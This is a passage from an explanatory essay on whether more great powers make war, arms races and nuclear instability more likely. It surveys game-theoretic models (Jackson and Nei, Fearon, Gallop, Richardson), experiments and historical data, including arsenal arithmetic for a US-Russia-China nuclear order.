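They prove that with three or more countries no network containing any alliance can meet all three conditions. The difficulty is that countries won't keep as many alliances as they need to be safe. For example, if five countries form a ring in which each is allied with its two neighbours, country 1 has countries 2 and 5 as allies. If countries 3 and 5 then form an alliance, country 3 is linked to 2, 4 and 5, and all four can attack country 1 together. Country 1 is safe from this only if it can hold off the other four by itself, but in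 that case it doesn't need its allies and drops them.

In this model, only a world without alliances can be stable, and only if the weakest country can resist the two strongest together. With two equally strong countries, peace requires γ to be at least 1. With three, γ must be at least 2, because any two might combine against the third. Adding a fourth or fifth equally strong country leaves the requirement at 2, because the model considers only one new alliance at a time.

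Nuclear weapons alone do not produce stable alliances in the model, because the proof holds for any differences in strength and any advantage to defence. They could bring peace if every country had them, but then no country would need an ally. Jackson and Nei point out that most countries have no nuclear weapons, yet many of them are relatively at peace and have numerous allies.

Their explanation is trade, which they add in the second version of the model. A link between two countries now allows them to trade as well as fight together, and each country has an ideal number of partners. Countries therefore keep links they do not need for defence, and these extra links deter attackers. A country also has less reason to attack a partner, because conquest destroys their trade.

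An attack in the model needs at least two countries, so each attacker gets at most half of the spoils. No country therefore gains by attacking its own partner if the trade it would lose is worth at least half of the spoils. Jackson and Nei show that, under this condition, any network of equally strong countries with d partners each is stable if γ is at least (d + 1)/(d − 1). This threshold is about 1.67 with four partners each and 1.22 with ten. Jackson and Nei also identify networks that remain stable however large the spoils are, provided that no two countries share too many partners. If they share many, a country's own partners can easily combine against it.

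These results depend on strong assumptions. The larger force always wins once γ is taken into account, victims' allies always help when they can succeed, and the trade result treats all countries as alike. The results also depend on who can attack together. If all the attackers must be allied with one another, stable networks become possible even without trade when attack has the advantage and there are enough countries. Countries then keep more allies because they feel less safe without them. Jackson and Nei's looser rule fits the historical record better. Among 95 wars with at least three countries on one side, they found none in which both sides were groups of three or more countries all allied with one another.

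Their account fits the broad pattern of alliances. From 1816 to 1950, countries averaged 2.5 allies, and an alliance had about a 70% chance of lasting another five years. From 1951 to 2003, countries averaged 10.5 allies, and that chance was 95%. Between 1820–1959 and 1960–2000, the yearly number of wars per pair of countries fell by more than 90%, and the number per country fell by two-thirds.

The timing gives less support to the idea that trade caused the decline in wars. World exports were 11.9% of global output in 1913, shortly before the First World War, and only 7.1% in 1950. Yet by a rough calculation from Jackson and Nei's averages, wars per pair of countries in the 1950s had already fallen to about a quarter of the earlier level or less. Something other than a high level of trade probably started the decline, although trade may have helped to sustain it. Jackson and Nei accept that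 trade grew as new weapons appeared, incomes rose and more countries became democracies, and that their figures cannot establish causation.

Trade with third countries can also make war more likely. Jackson and Nei cite a 2008 study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, which found that two countries were less likely to have a military dispute when they traded more with each other, but more likely when one of them traded more with everyone else. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. Extra partners may therefore protect a country from attack but also make it more willing to start a war.

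### Simulated worlds with many states

Models solved on paper must limit either the number of states or their choices. From the 1970s, political scientists also built computer simulations in which dozens of states followed fixed rules. In *Machiavelli in Machina* (1977), Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka divided a map into hexagons and gave each state an imperfect estimate of its neighbours' power. States attacked when they expected to win, could seek allies, and took territory when they won. Many runs ended with one state ruling the whole map. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll extended this design in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990) to compare states that sought power with states that tried to balance it.

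As with the Italian city-states, small risks add up if conquered states never return. If the chance that some state becomes strong enough to conquer the rest is 2% per decade, it is 64% over 500 years. Whether a simulation ends in an empire therefore depends partly on how long it runs and whether it allows conquered peoples to break away.

In Lars-Erik Cederman's simulations, described in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), giving defenders an advantage or letting states form defensive alliances could make dominance by one state more likely. These protections slow conquest, but they also keep potential rivals small, so a state that still manages to conquer others may face no rival its own size.

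## Whether more parties can still agree and trust one another

War destroys part of what states are fighting over, so states that can foresee roughly how a war would end have a reason to settle beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that any explanation of war between rational states has to show why they failed to reach such a settlement. He thinks many familiar explanations don't do this, including anarchy and the usual accounts of the security dilemma. His argument covers two states and doesn't always hold when a third is added.

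### Why two states always have a deal

Suppose two players have to split $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30.

In Powell's model, state A wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs state A an amount a and state B an amount b. Both states would rather settle than fight if A's share is between p − a and p + b. This range always exists because both costs are positive.

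This result assumes that there is a true chance of victory, that leaders don't prefer gambles to certain outcomes, and that the stake is divisible. Fearon thinks few leaders have liked gambling on war, with Hitler as a possible exception. He also doubts that many stakes are indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold. But states can usually trade one issue for another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Mafia bosses have even used lotteries to share out building contracts. When states fail to find such compromises, he suspects that domestic politics is more to blame than the stake itself.

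That leaves two main reasons for rational states to fight: commitment problems and private information that states have a reason to misrepresent. If both players in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. They could resolve their disagreement by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply believe the other.

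In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own largely untested army, but it couldn't prove its strength to the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. Russia therefore refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

### What third states might do

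The Russo-Japanese case shows that two states are enough for this kind of mistake. When other powers are involved, governments have more to misjudge, including the intentions of third states, which Fearon lists among the things a government may know better than its opponent does.

The July 1914 crisis is his main example of how hard it is to learn those intentions. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The German government had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warning had little effect. On 26 July the German ambassador in London began to report that Britain might join France and Russia. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that Britain and France might back Russia because they mistook German threats for a bluff. Yet he avoided asking the British directly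 what they would do, partly to hide how strongly Germany supported Austria-Hungary's plans. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was much harder for anyone to back down.

Governments can make their warnings more believable by backing them with burdensome commitments, such as signing an alliance or stationing troops in the country they mean to protect. But some of the most convincing signals, such as mobilising an army, also make war more likely. Each additional power that could decide the outcome is therefore another government whose words its rivals have reason to doubt.

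Private information can also spread a war from one pair of states to another. *Rationalist Explanations for Two-Front War* models a central state with an enemy on each side. War can break out with both enemies even if there is private information about only one of them, because the result of the first war changes the balance in the second. The other enemy may join while the central state is busy, as in the Napoleonic Wars. Or the central state may attack one enemy early to be stronger against the other, which is the paper's interpretation of Germany's position in the First World War.

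### Dividing a prize among three

In all these cases, the states fail to reach a deal that exists. With three states, there may be no safe deal, even if all three have complete information.

Let three equally strong states divide one unit. Any two of them can take everything from the third, at a cost of c to each attacker, and can split the proceeds however they like. A pair gains from attacking unless its members already hold at least 1 − 2c between them. That means the third state can hold no more than 2c. The same limit applies to each of the three states, so together they can safely hold at most 6c. They have to divide the whole unit, so:

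6c ≥ 1, or c ≥ 1/6

If A, B and C divide $100, and any two can seize the third's share by attacking at a cost of $10 each, no division is safe. With equal shares, A and B together hold about $67 but could have $80 after costs by attacking C. C could try to buy them off by keeping only $20 and giving them $40 each, but then A and C together hold $60 and would gain by attacking B.

As Fearon's reasoning implies, for any one war there is still a division that all three states would prefer to fighting it. But each pair of states can threaten a different war, and a concession that prevents one makes another more likely.

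A defender of Fearon could correctly reply that this is a commitment problem. If none of the three knew which of them would be left out, all would gain by binding themselves to equal shares, because each would get $33 for certain instead of an average of about $27 from a war with a randomly chosen victim. But this means that a third state can create a commitment problem where two states with fixed strength would have none.

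The calculation extends to more states. Suppose n states are equally strong, every state outside an attacking coalition resists it, and m is the smallest number of states that together outweigh the rest. A safe division then requires c to be at least (n − m)/(nm).

| Equal states | Smallest winning coalition | Cost per attacker needed for a safe division | Same cost as a share of what one state holds |
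|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 16.7% of the total | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 8.3% | 33% |
| 5 | 3 | 13.3% | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | 8.3% | 50% |

In this example, four states can agree more easily than three or five, because two against two is a draw and an attacking coalition needs a third member to win. The danger of war therefore doesn't grow steadily with the number of states.

The illustration probably overstates the danger. It assumes that the larger side is certain to win and that the attackers keep their agreement about the spoils. But partners who fear each other may not attack at all. The illustration also requires that attackers lose fairly little in a war. Among three states, peace is possible once each attacker would lose half of what it holds by attacking, and losses from nuclear retaliation would be far greater than that.

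### Three states and one policy

Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, proves that three states can lack a peaceful settlement even when they do not form coalitions. In his model, the states disagree about a policy that affects them all, such as how far a country may develop its nuclear programme. The policy is a point on a line, and each state loses more the further the policy is from its own ideal. The winner of a war sets the policy at its ideal, and each state's chance of winning is proportional to its strength.

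Gallop sets up the model to favour peace. Each of the three states knows the others' strength, aims and costs, and any agreement is perfectly enforceable. If a policy exists that would satisfy all three, one is proposed. Each state then accepts the proposal or attacks one of the others, and if only two are fighting, the third decides whether to join.

In this model, two states always have a policy both would accept, because each compares the offer with the same war. With three states, each can compare the offer with a different war. For example, A, B and C could be equally strong states with ideal policies of 0, 0.5 and 1. War costs A 0.125, B 0.5 and C 0.1.

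- By attacking B, A can expect an average policy of 0.25. After adding its cost of war, it accepts nothing above 0.375.
- By attacking A, C can expect an average policy of 0.5. After subtracting its cost, it accepts nothing below 0.4. It would do better still by attacking B.

If the third state always stands aside, no policy satisfies both A and C. But here C would join a war between A and B, because it dislikes both of their ideal policies. A war among all three would give an average policy of 0.5, so A accepts anything up to 0.625. A would also join a war between B and C, so C loses the better option of fighting B alone. Every policy from 0.4 to 0.625 then keeps the peace.

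In this example, the third state creates the danger of war and then removes it, but that doesn't always work. If B is three times as strong as each of the others and has an ideal policy of 0.1, and A's cost of war falls to 0.1, A accepts nothing above 0.36 even when it expects C to join. C still demands at least 0.4, so there is a war. Gallop suggests the Taiwan Strait as a case of successful deterrence, because the prospect of American intervention makes moderate policies tolerable to China. His example of failure is Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, which Syria could neither prevent nor ignore.

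To see how common such failures are, Gallop solved the model for 6,888,000 combinations of strengths, costs and aims. War occurred in 75,051 of them, or about 1.1%, so most three-sided disputes in the model have a peaceful solution. That percentage depends on which combinations he included, so it doesn't estimate how often real disputes end in war. War was generally more common when the states' aims were further apart and when their strengths were more equal.

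Whether states can agree depends heavily on what they are disputing. Gallop notes that a peaceful division always exists when three states are dividing a good rather than choosing a policy and each fights for itself. The $100 example has no safe division because pairs can combine and share the proceeds. In Gallop's model, by contrast, wars become rarer when two allies gain an advantage from fighting side by side, although the wars that do occur involve more states. A large enough advantage eliminates war.

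Gallop also cites figures for real military disputes, a category that includes threats and displays of force. Disputes with more than two participants had a 15% chance of becoming wars, compared with 2% for those with only two. The chance was about 10% for disputes with exactly three. These numbers fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because serious disputes attract more participants and some states join only after a war has started.

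His model is an exception to Fearon's claim that multipolarity can cause war between rational states only through an information or commitment problem. It also contradicts the usual advice about uncertainty, because when no policy satisfies everyone, the best hope for peace may be that an extreme state overestimates the strength of the moderate ones.

### Strength that changes over time

In Gallop's model, states settle a single dispute and their strengths stay fixed. When strengths change, states again face the commitment problem that Copeland describes for declining powers. Fearon adds that a declining state may attack even if it never expects its rival to attack, because the peace it would get later would be bad enough to make war now the better choice.

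In his model, the rising state can make new demands every year. Suppose that each year matters 90% as much as the one before, and that the rising state's chance of winning a war will jump from one-third to two-thirds next year. The declining state then attacks now unless the damage it would suffer from war exceeds half the value of the whole territory. The rising state would offer a better deal, but even giving up the whole territory for a year wouldn't make up for what it will take afterwards.

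Such a jump between two powers would require very unequal growth or a new weapon. Among three equal powers, one state changing sides is enough, because a power that faced two opponents then has a partner and faces only one. *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation that adds a third actor to this kind of model, finds that shifts in alliances may cause war. States can reduce the danger by sharing gains. In the eighteenth century, European powers expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals take compensation, which Fearon interprets as a way to remove the rivals' motive for attacking.

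*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries with complete information, whose strength changes partly by chance and partly with how much they consume. If the countries care enough about the future, war is inevitable and quickly spreads to all of them. If they are less patient, peace is easier when they are equally strong or when something preserves existing inequalities. Changing the number of countries has no consistent effect.

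*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2016) explains the logic with a similar model, in which firms can drive one another into bankruptcy. Suppose each of three firms, at its strongest, would have a 50% chance of being the only survivor of a price war. A patient firm can wait until it is strongest and then fight, so it won't accept less than half of the long-run profits, and three firms cannot each have half. The firm that is strongest today knows that its rivals will break any promise to share once they are stronger, so it fights immediately.

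This helps to explain why adding participants doesn't consistently make cooperation easier or harder. The average share is a half with two equal firms but only a fifth with five, so when there are more firms, a smaller chance of total victory is enough to tempt one to fight. But each firm also has more rivals to outlast, which lowers that chance. Wiseman finds that a given number of firms can sometimes cooperate when one more or one fewer could not. The possibility of new entrants helps firms cooperate, because a newcomer is more willing to challenge a lone survivor than a group.

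The conclusion that patience leads to war depends on the losses from fighting being temporary and the gains permanent, as in a price war that ends with the survivor keeping the market. A nuclear war might leave nothing worth keeping, and conquered peoples can rebel, so the result fits an age of conquest better than the present. Still, it shows that patience, which usually makes cooperation easier in repeated games, can sometimes make it harder.

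### How much suspicion peace can survive

Suspicion alone can lead to war even when a good deal is available, as in the Stag Hunt. A repeated game that ends with the first attack shows how suspicious players can be of each other before peace breaks down, and how that limit changes as the number of players grows. AI models play a game of this kind in an experiment described later.

In each round, every player attacks or holds back. A player scores 4 for attacking alone, 3 if everyone holds back, 2 if it attacks and so does someone else, and 1 if it holds back while someone else attacks. After a peaceful round there is a one-half chance of another. Lasting peace is then worth:

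3 + 3/2 + 3/4 + … = 6

A player who attacks while everyone else holds back gets only 4, less than it would get by holding back too. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, whether there are two players, five or fifty.

But no player can be certain that the others will hold back. Let q be the chance that no other player attacks in the first round, and suppose that peace will last if that round is peaceful. Holding back is worth 6q + (1 − q) and attacking is worth 4q + 2(1 − q), so holding back is at least as good when q is at least one-third.

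That threshold is the same for any number of players, but more players make it harder to reach. If n − 1 rivals decide independently, each can have at most a 1 − (1/3)^(1/(n−1)) chance of attacking, as shown in the middle column of the table. The last column is for the case where peace is not secure after one round and the danger is the same in every round. The chance that nobody else attacks must then be at least 62% per round.

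| Players | Tolerable chance that each rival attacks, if only the first round is dangerous | If every round is equally dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 38% |
| 3 | 42% | 21% |
| 5 | 24% | 11% |
| 8 | 15% | 7% |

Adding a third player lowers the tolerable level of suspicion by more than a third in the middle column and by almost half in the last. So, as in the one-round Stag Hunt, a level of suspicion that two players can tolerate may be too much for three. But five players who each expect a 5% chance of attack from every rival still have no reason to strike in either column.

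Because the game ends, the size of the payoffs matters as well as their ranking. Subtracting one point from every score raises the required chance that nobody else attacks from one-third to one-half. With three players, this means a player can tolerate at most a 29% perceived chance that any given rival will attack, down from 42%.

Assuming that all payoffs end after an attack also makes peace easier to sustain, because the attacker loses its future payoffs too. Suppose instead that the first attack starts a war in which every player scores 2 in each later round. A successful surprise attack is then worth 4 + 2 = 6, the same as lasting peace, so any suspicion that another player will attack makes attacking the better choice. If the attacker keeps scoring 4 in each later round as a conqueror, it gets 8 in total and peace is no longer an equilibrium.

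Fearon makes the same point with two gunslingers, each of whom would like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition cannot make them cooperate, however long they expect to live, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. A third gunslinger could punish the killer. This is the main benefit of a third party that the table leaves out. In the table, any attack harms everyone who holds back, but a real attack may harm only one state.

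### Group size in experiments with people

These thresholds show how much suspicion players can tolerate, but not how suspicious they are. The classic experiment on groups in which one person can spoil the outcome for everyone comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned:

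$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number)

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. The game is a Stag Hunt with many players, in which everyone likes full cooperation best but cooperating is risky.

If players could choose only 1 or 7, choosing 7 would make sense if there was at least a 50% chance that everyone else would too. A player with one partner could therefore accept a 50% chance that the partner would choose 1. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 would need to have less than a 5% chance of choosing 1.

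Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds, and after each round they learned the lowest number anyone in their group had chosen. Only 2 of the 107 people chose 1 in the first round. From the fourth round on, the lowest number was 1 in every group, and 77 people chose it in the tenth. Some of the participants later played in pairs. Most pairs who stayed together reached 7, even though they had already seen cooperation collapse in a large group. Pairs whose members changed every round did less well, so a lasting relationship mattered as well as group size.

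The large groups did worse partly because 15 people are more likely than two to include someone who chooses a low number. But individuals also changed their behaviour, and most ended up making the choice that almost nobody had made at first. In later experiments, groups of three also cooperated more easily than groups of six, so the effect appears in groups closer in size to the number of great powers.

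Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that the participants were uncertain only about one another's choices. They had no hidden strengths or costs, and nobody could gain by exploiting the others. Fearon doubts that a small number of states would fail to coordinate in a pure Stag Hunt, because they could talk to each other. The participants could not, so the experiment doesn't contradict him.

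Talking would probably help less in the war game, because a player who plans to attack can gain by lying. The attacker scores 4 if the others hold back and 2 if they don't, so a promise of peace pays off if the others believe it. In the other game, a person who plans to choose 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others do, and so has no reason to lie about it.

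## Whether arms races stay bounded when more states join

States that hold back from attacking may still arm against one another. An arms race is bounded if arsenals eventually level off, and unbounded if each increase provokes a larger one. The standard model comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who began writing equations for the causes of war during the First World War. *Lewis Fry Richardson* (Gleditsch 2020) collects later scholars' assessments of his work.

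### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the arms of two states. Richardson's model gives the speed at which each state's arms grow:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The first term, ky, is the first state's reaction to its rival's arms. The second, −ax, is the burden of its own arms, which grows as it arms and makes further increases harder. The last, g, is a standing grievance that would make the state arm even if its rival had no weapons. The second equation has the same three parts.

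The race levels off if the burdens outweigh the reactions, that is, if ab > kl. For two identical states the condition is a > k, and each state's arms settle at g/(a − k). A bigger grievance, g, raises that level but can't make a bounded race unbounded.

Now let N identical states all react to one another. Each has N − 1 rivals, so if all are equally armed, each state's arms grow at a speed of:

dx/dt = (N − 1)kx − ax + g

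The arms race settles only if (N − 1)k is less than a, where N is the number of states, k is how strongly each state reacts to each rival's arms, and a is the burden of its own arms. The table uses a = 1, k = 0.4 and a grievance of 1.

| States | Total reaction to rivals | Arms of each state in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | No limit |

Adding a third state triples the arms that each state holds, and adding a fourth makes arms grow without limit. If the unit of time is a year, the four states' arms eventually double about every three and a half years, even though no state has become more hostile to any other.

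MacKay (2018), in *When Lanchester met Richardson*, quotes Richardson's observation that three nations can be unstable together even if each pair of them would be stable. For example, if each state reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6, any two would settle if they were alone. Three would not, because each reacts to two rivals, and the total of 1.2 is above the stability limit of 1. Equality between states doesn't prevent this, since in this model the gap between any two states' arms shrinks over time even while the arms of both grow without limit.

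### Adding hostility or dividing it

All of this assumes that a new rival adds to a state's reactions and leaves the old ones as strong as before. Suppose instead that each state has a fixed total reaction of k and splits it equally, so that it reacts to each rival with a strength of k/(N − 1). Its total reaction is then:

(N − 1) × k/(N − 1) = k

The race settles whenever k is less than a, regardless of the number of states. With the numbers above, each state ends up with 1.67 whether there are two states or twenty, so the world still has more weapons in total when it has more states. Deutsch and Singer's argument from limited attention relies on this kind of division.

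In intermediate cases, more states can join before the race becomes unbounded. If each state's reaction to each rival falls only with the square root of the number of rivals, the race in the example settles with up to seven states but grows without limit with eight.

The better assumption depends partly on the weapons. An army that guards one frontier has to move before it can fight on another, so a state can discount the part of a rival's army that a third state ties down. But a long-range missile can threaten several countries from the same place. *Multilateral Arms Races* analyses a game in which, as with the missile, any state's military advance threatens both of the others. A state that arms alone gets a payoff of 4/3, and the other two get 1/3 each.

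Whether an arms race stays bounded also depends on which states treat each other as rivals. Suppose the four states in the example form two alliances of two, and allies ignore each other's arms. Each state now reacts to two rivals instead of three, its total reaction falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and the race settles. Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, similarly finds that alliances can keep a race among three states bounded. If all three are hostile to each other, each fears that the other two will combine, and they arm without limit. If two are openly allied against the third, the weaker side builds up until it is close to parity, and then both sides reduce their arms. If one state has secret treaties with both of the others, it disarms at once, and the other two race to parity and then disarm as well.

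In Hunter's model, the possibility of new alignments drives the arms race, and fixed blocs calm it. This complicates the case for multipolarity, whose defenders value shifting alignments because they keep states from becoming permanent enemies. But blocs have to be reliable to have this calming effect. Paul Diehl, a political scientist writing in Gleditsch's volume, objects to Richardson's assumption that allies stop reacting to each other's arms, since some allies, such as Greece and Turkey, are also rivals.

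### Tests against real spending

Richardson compared his equations with military spending from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support for them. But he grouped the European powers into two alliances, so the comparison can't show what happens as the number of independent states grows. Ron Smith, an economist who also contributes to the volume, points out that spending can grow exponentially for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from the arms industry, or because two states are both responding to a third.

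Richardson applied the model to ten separate countries, using conditions in 1935. He had no statistical method for estimating how strongly each country reacted to each of the others, so in September 1938 he assigned the numbers himself, based on years of following British radio and the *Glasgow Herald*. He apologised that the exercise was partly art, or perhaps caricature. About eighty years later, the political scientist Michael Ward ran the model on a computer, using Richardson's numbers and spending figures from the period. In the simulation, spending by Germany, France, Britain and the Soviet Union grew explosively.

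Ward's result shows that Richardson's model can produce something like the arms race of the 1930s, but this is weak evidence that the model is right, because Richardson chose the reactions when the race was already well under way. Ward also thinks that Richardson underestimated how much high spending discourages further increases in peacetime, and that the simulated race is probably too explosive because each country responds to so many others. The second criticism suggests that a country's real hostility toward several others isn't simply the sum of its hostility toward each.

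Ward then looked at more recent figures for thirteen countries, all from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Saudi Arabia's military spending was growing by about 9% a year, and China's, India's and Israel's by 5% or 6%. In the other nine countries it was nearly flat. So a system with many armed states can go for years without a general arms race. Ward also mapped which governments were in material conflict with one another in 2017, which includes coercion and assaults as well as fighting. Most of it was in a few clusters, including India and Pakistan, and the United States, China and Russia. Most other pairs of countries had little to react to. Spending could therefore have stayed level because most countries had few rivals, even if they reacted fully to each one's arms. Ward recommends estimating these reactions from modern data but had not yet done so.

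Evidence for the two-state equations is also limited. Smith reports that India and Pakistan fitted them better than most rivals from 1962 to 1997, but that the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both countries became openly nuclear powers.

An unbounded arms race does not have to end in war. A critic told Richardson that infinite spending would more naturally lead to bankruptcy than war. Richardson replied that no state was known to have gone bankrupt from an arms race, which Diehl says is still true. But Richardson also found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. According to Diehl, scholars agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances but still dispute whether they cause wars or are a symptom of the hostility that does.

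### Chaos as a stand-in for war

In Richardson's equations, arms levels either settle or grow for ever. Real states have limited budgets, and a model that includes a ceiling on spending can also produce chaos, in which spending fluctuates without ever repeating itself and a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a completely different path.

In *The "Long Peace"*, the physicist Alvin Saperstein (1991) models two competing states and gradually strengthens their links with a third. Predictable competition represents cold war, and the change to chaos represents the outbreak of hot war. As the links strengthen, competition stays predictable under a narrower range of conditions. Saperstein takes this as support for the view that three powers are less stable than two.

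A simpler model than Saperstein's shows how this can happen. Suppose a state's rival spent a share y of its resources on arms last year, and the state responds this year by spending a share of ry(1 − y). The reaction is strong at first and weakens as the rival approaches the limit of what it can spend. With two equal states, spending settles if r is below 3 and can become chaotic above about 3.57. With three equal states, if each adds together its reactions to its two rivals, both thresholds fall by half, to 1.5 and about 1.79. If each divides its reaction between them, the thresholds don't change, so here too the effect of a third state depends on whether hostility is added or divided.

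Chaotic arms spending can stay within narrow limits indefinitely. Siegfried Grossmann and Gottfried Mayer-Kress, two physicists who studied similar models, rejected equating chaos with war and thought the main danger was spending that grows without limit. Equating the two assumes that governments fight when they can't predict what comes next, but predictability can also lead to war. In Fearon's model of shifting power, the declining state attacks because it can foresee exactly how much stronger its rival will be next year.

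In *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security*, Saperstein (1994) calls it a postulate that a wider stable range means a less war-prone world, and he describes his models as "not empirically founded". Even if the postulate is right, a smaller stable range need not make war more likely, because all real rivalries might lie well within the smaller range.

### Three nuclear arsenals

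Hunter's three hostile states each fear the other two combined. If each insists on having at least as many weapons as both rivals together, no arms race can ever satisfy them. Call the arsenals A, B and C. The first two states require:

A ≥ B + C

B ≥ A + C

Adding these gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, which is possible only if C is zero. Two states' demands produce the contradiction, whatever the third wants. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a navy as large as the next two combined. One country can achieve that, but its rivals can't achieve it at the same time.

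A state might have a good reason to want more forces than its two rivals combined. MacKay describes a model of a three-sided war of attrition in which each side wants to finish with the greatest possible lead over the others. Either one side is strong enough to beat the other two together, or all three destroy one another. If their forces are equally effective, a side needs that many to win.

Nuclear deterrence needs much less. If retaliation is enough to deter an attack, as Waltz argues, a state needs only enough weapons that would survive one. Suppose that it takes R surviving warheads to deter, and that each warhead used in a surprise attack destroys s of the victim's warheads on average. If N states have equal arsenals, and each fears an attack by all the others at once, each needs at least:

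R/(1 − (N − 1)s)

This is possible only if (N − 1)s is less than 1, which has the same form as Richardson's condition. The table shows the arsenal each state needs if 100 survivors are enough.

| Warheads destroyed by each attacking warhead | Two states | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 125 | 143 |
| 0.4 | 167 | 500 | Impossible |
| 0.8 | 500 | Impossible | Impossible |

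A third state can make security impossible for all three when weapons are easy to destroy, but it makes little difference when they are hard to destroy. A state with 100 warheads on submarines that nobody can find meets the requirement however many weapons its rivals build. If it needs 100 for each of two rivals, it can put 200 at sea, which is still a fixed number. A missile that carries several warheads in a known silo is a tempting target, because one attacking warhead can destroy them all. s can then be greater than 1, and even two states can't both be safe.

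### The United States, Russia and China

This arithmetic matters now because China is expanding its nuclear forces. Litwak argues in *Tripolar Instability* that a system of two nuclear powers is giving way to one of three, and that the "balance of terror" is becoming less stable. Litwak is also concerned that this change is happening while Russia makes nuclear threats over Ukraine, China holds military exercises around Taiwan, arms control agreements disappear, and new technologies make deterrence harder to maintain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

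The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Suppose both are at that limit, China deploys 600, and the United States decides to match Russia and China combined, which takes 2,150. If Russia insists on equality with the United States, it also goes to 2,150, and the United States then needs 2,750. Every round adds another 600, even if China never builds another warhead and Russia doesn't regard China as a threat.

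The less alarmed view is that the United States does not need as many nuclear weapons as China and Russia combined. Public estimates in 2025 gave China about 600 warheads, and the American and Russian military stockpiles were each several times larger. China had deterred both countries for decades with fewer than 600. If a much smaller force could deter two superpowers, the United States should be able to deter two rivals without matching their combined total, provided enough of its weapons would survive an attack. A three-sided nuclear order has also been predicted since at least 2000, when IDA's *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability*, a study for the US Defense Department, described relations among the major powers as becoming more tripolar.

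On numbers alone, the less alarmed view is more convincing, because a race to match two rivals can't be won and deterrence doesn't require it. The alarmed view is stronger on technology, because better sensors and more accurate missiles could make hidden forces easier to destroy. In the table above, raising s from 0.1 to 0.4 quadruples the arsenal that each of three states needs. Even if all three arsenals are secure, two crises could happen at once, and a government fighting one nuclear power would have to consider what the other might do.

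### More nuclear states and the chance of nuclear war

Waltz (1981) argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* that more nuclear states might make the world safer. He noted that nuclear weapons had spread slowly, to seven states in 35 years, counting India and Israel. Nine states now have them.

The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator treated the question as a problem in probability, first in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (Intriligator and Brito, 1981). *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996) argues that a model has to predict not only whether an additional nuclear power makes each state more or less likely to start a deliberate nuclear war, but by how much.

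As with attacks in general, going from two nuclear states to three raises the total risk unless the risk from each state falls by about a third. Going from nine to ten raises it unless the risk from each falls by about a tenth. If additional nuclear states make the others more cautious, a tenth state is more likely to lower the total risk than a third state was. But it may add less caution, since every existing nuclear state already has eight others to worry about.

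Fear of retaliation can't deter a false alarm or an unauthorised launch, so adding a nuclear state can raise the total risk of war even if it makes every state more cautious. Suppose each of three nuclear states has a 0.2% chance per year of starting a nuclear war deliberately and a 0.1% chance of starting one by accident. The total is about 0.9%. A fourth state joins, and each state's chance of an accident stays the same. If each state's chance of a deliberate attack falls to 0.1%, the total falls to about 0.8%. If it falls only to 0.15%, the total rises to about 1%.

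Intriligator and Brito also argued that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. Disarmament could lead to war by leaving fewer warheads to survive a surprise attack. If each attacking warhead destroys an average of 0.8 enemy warheads, a state with 500 would have 100 left after an attack by an equally armed rival. If both states first cut their arsenals to 200, only 40 would survive, which might be too few to deter the attack. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that Intriligator and Brito's results depend on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack, what would deter it and what a nuclear war would be like. If the prospect of losing even a few cities is enough to deter an attacker, both states could disarm a long way without making war more likely.

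## What the historical record shows

Since the 1960s scholars have tested claims about polarity by counting past wars. Most use data from the Correlates of War project, which Singer founded in 1963 and which covers wars, alliances and national power since 1816. In 1972 Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey compared how unequal the great powers were, at five-year intervals from 1820, with how much war followed. Greater equality was followed by less war in the nineteenth century, as balance-of-power writers expect, but by more war in the twentieth, as Organski expects.

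They measured inequality with an index of concentration:

concentration = √[(Σs² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)]

N is the number of great powers, and s is each power's share of their combined population, industry and armed forces. The index is 0 when all have equal shares and 1 when one state has everything. Some invented examples show which differences the index can and can't detect.

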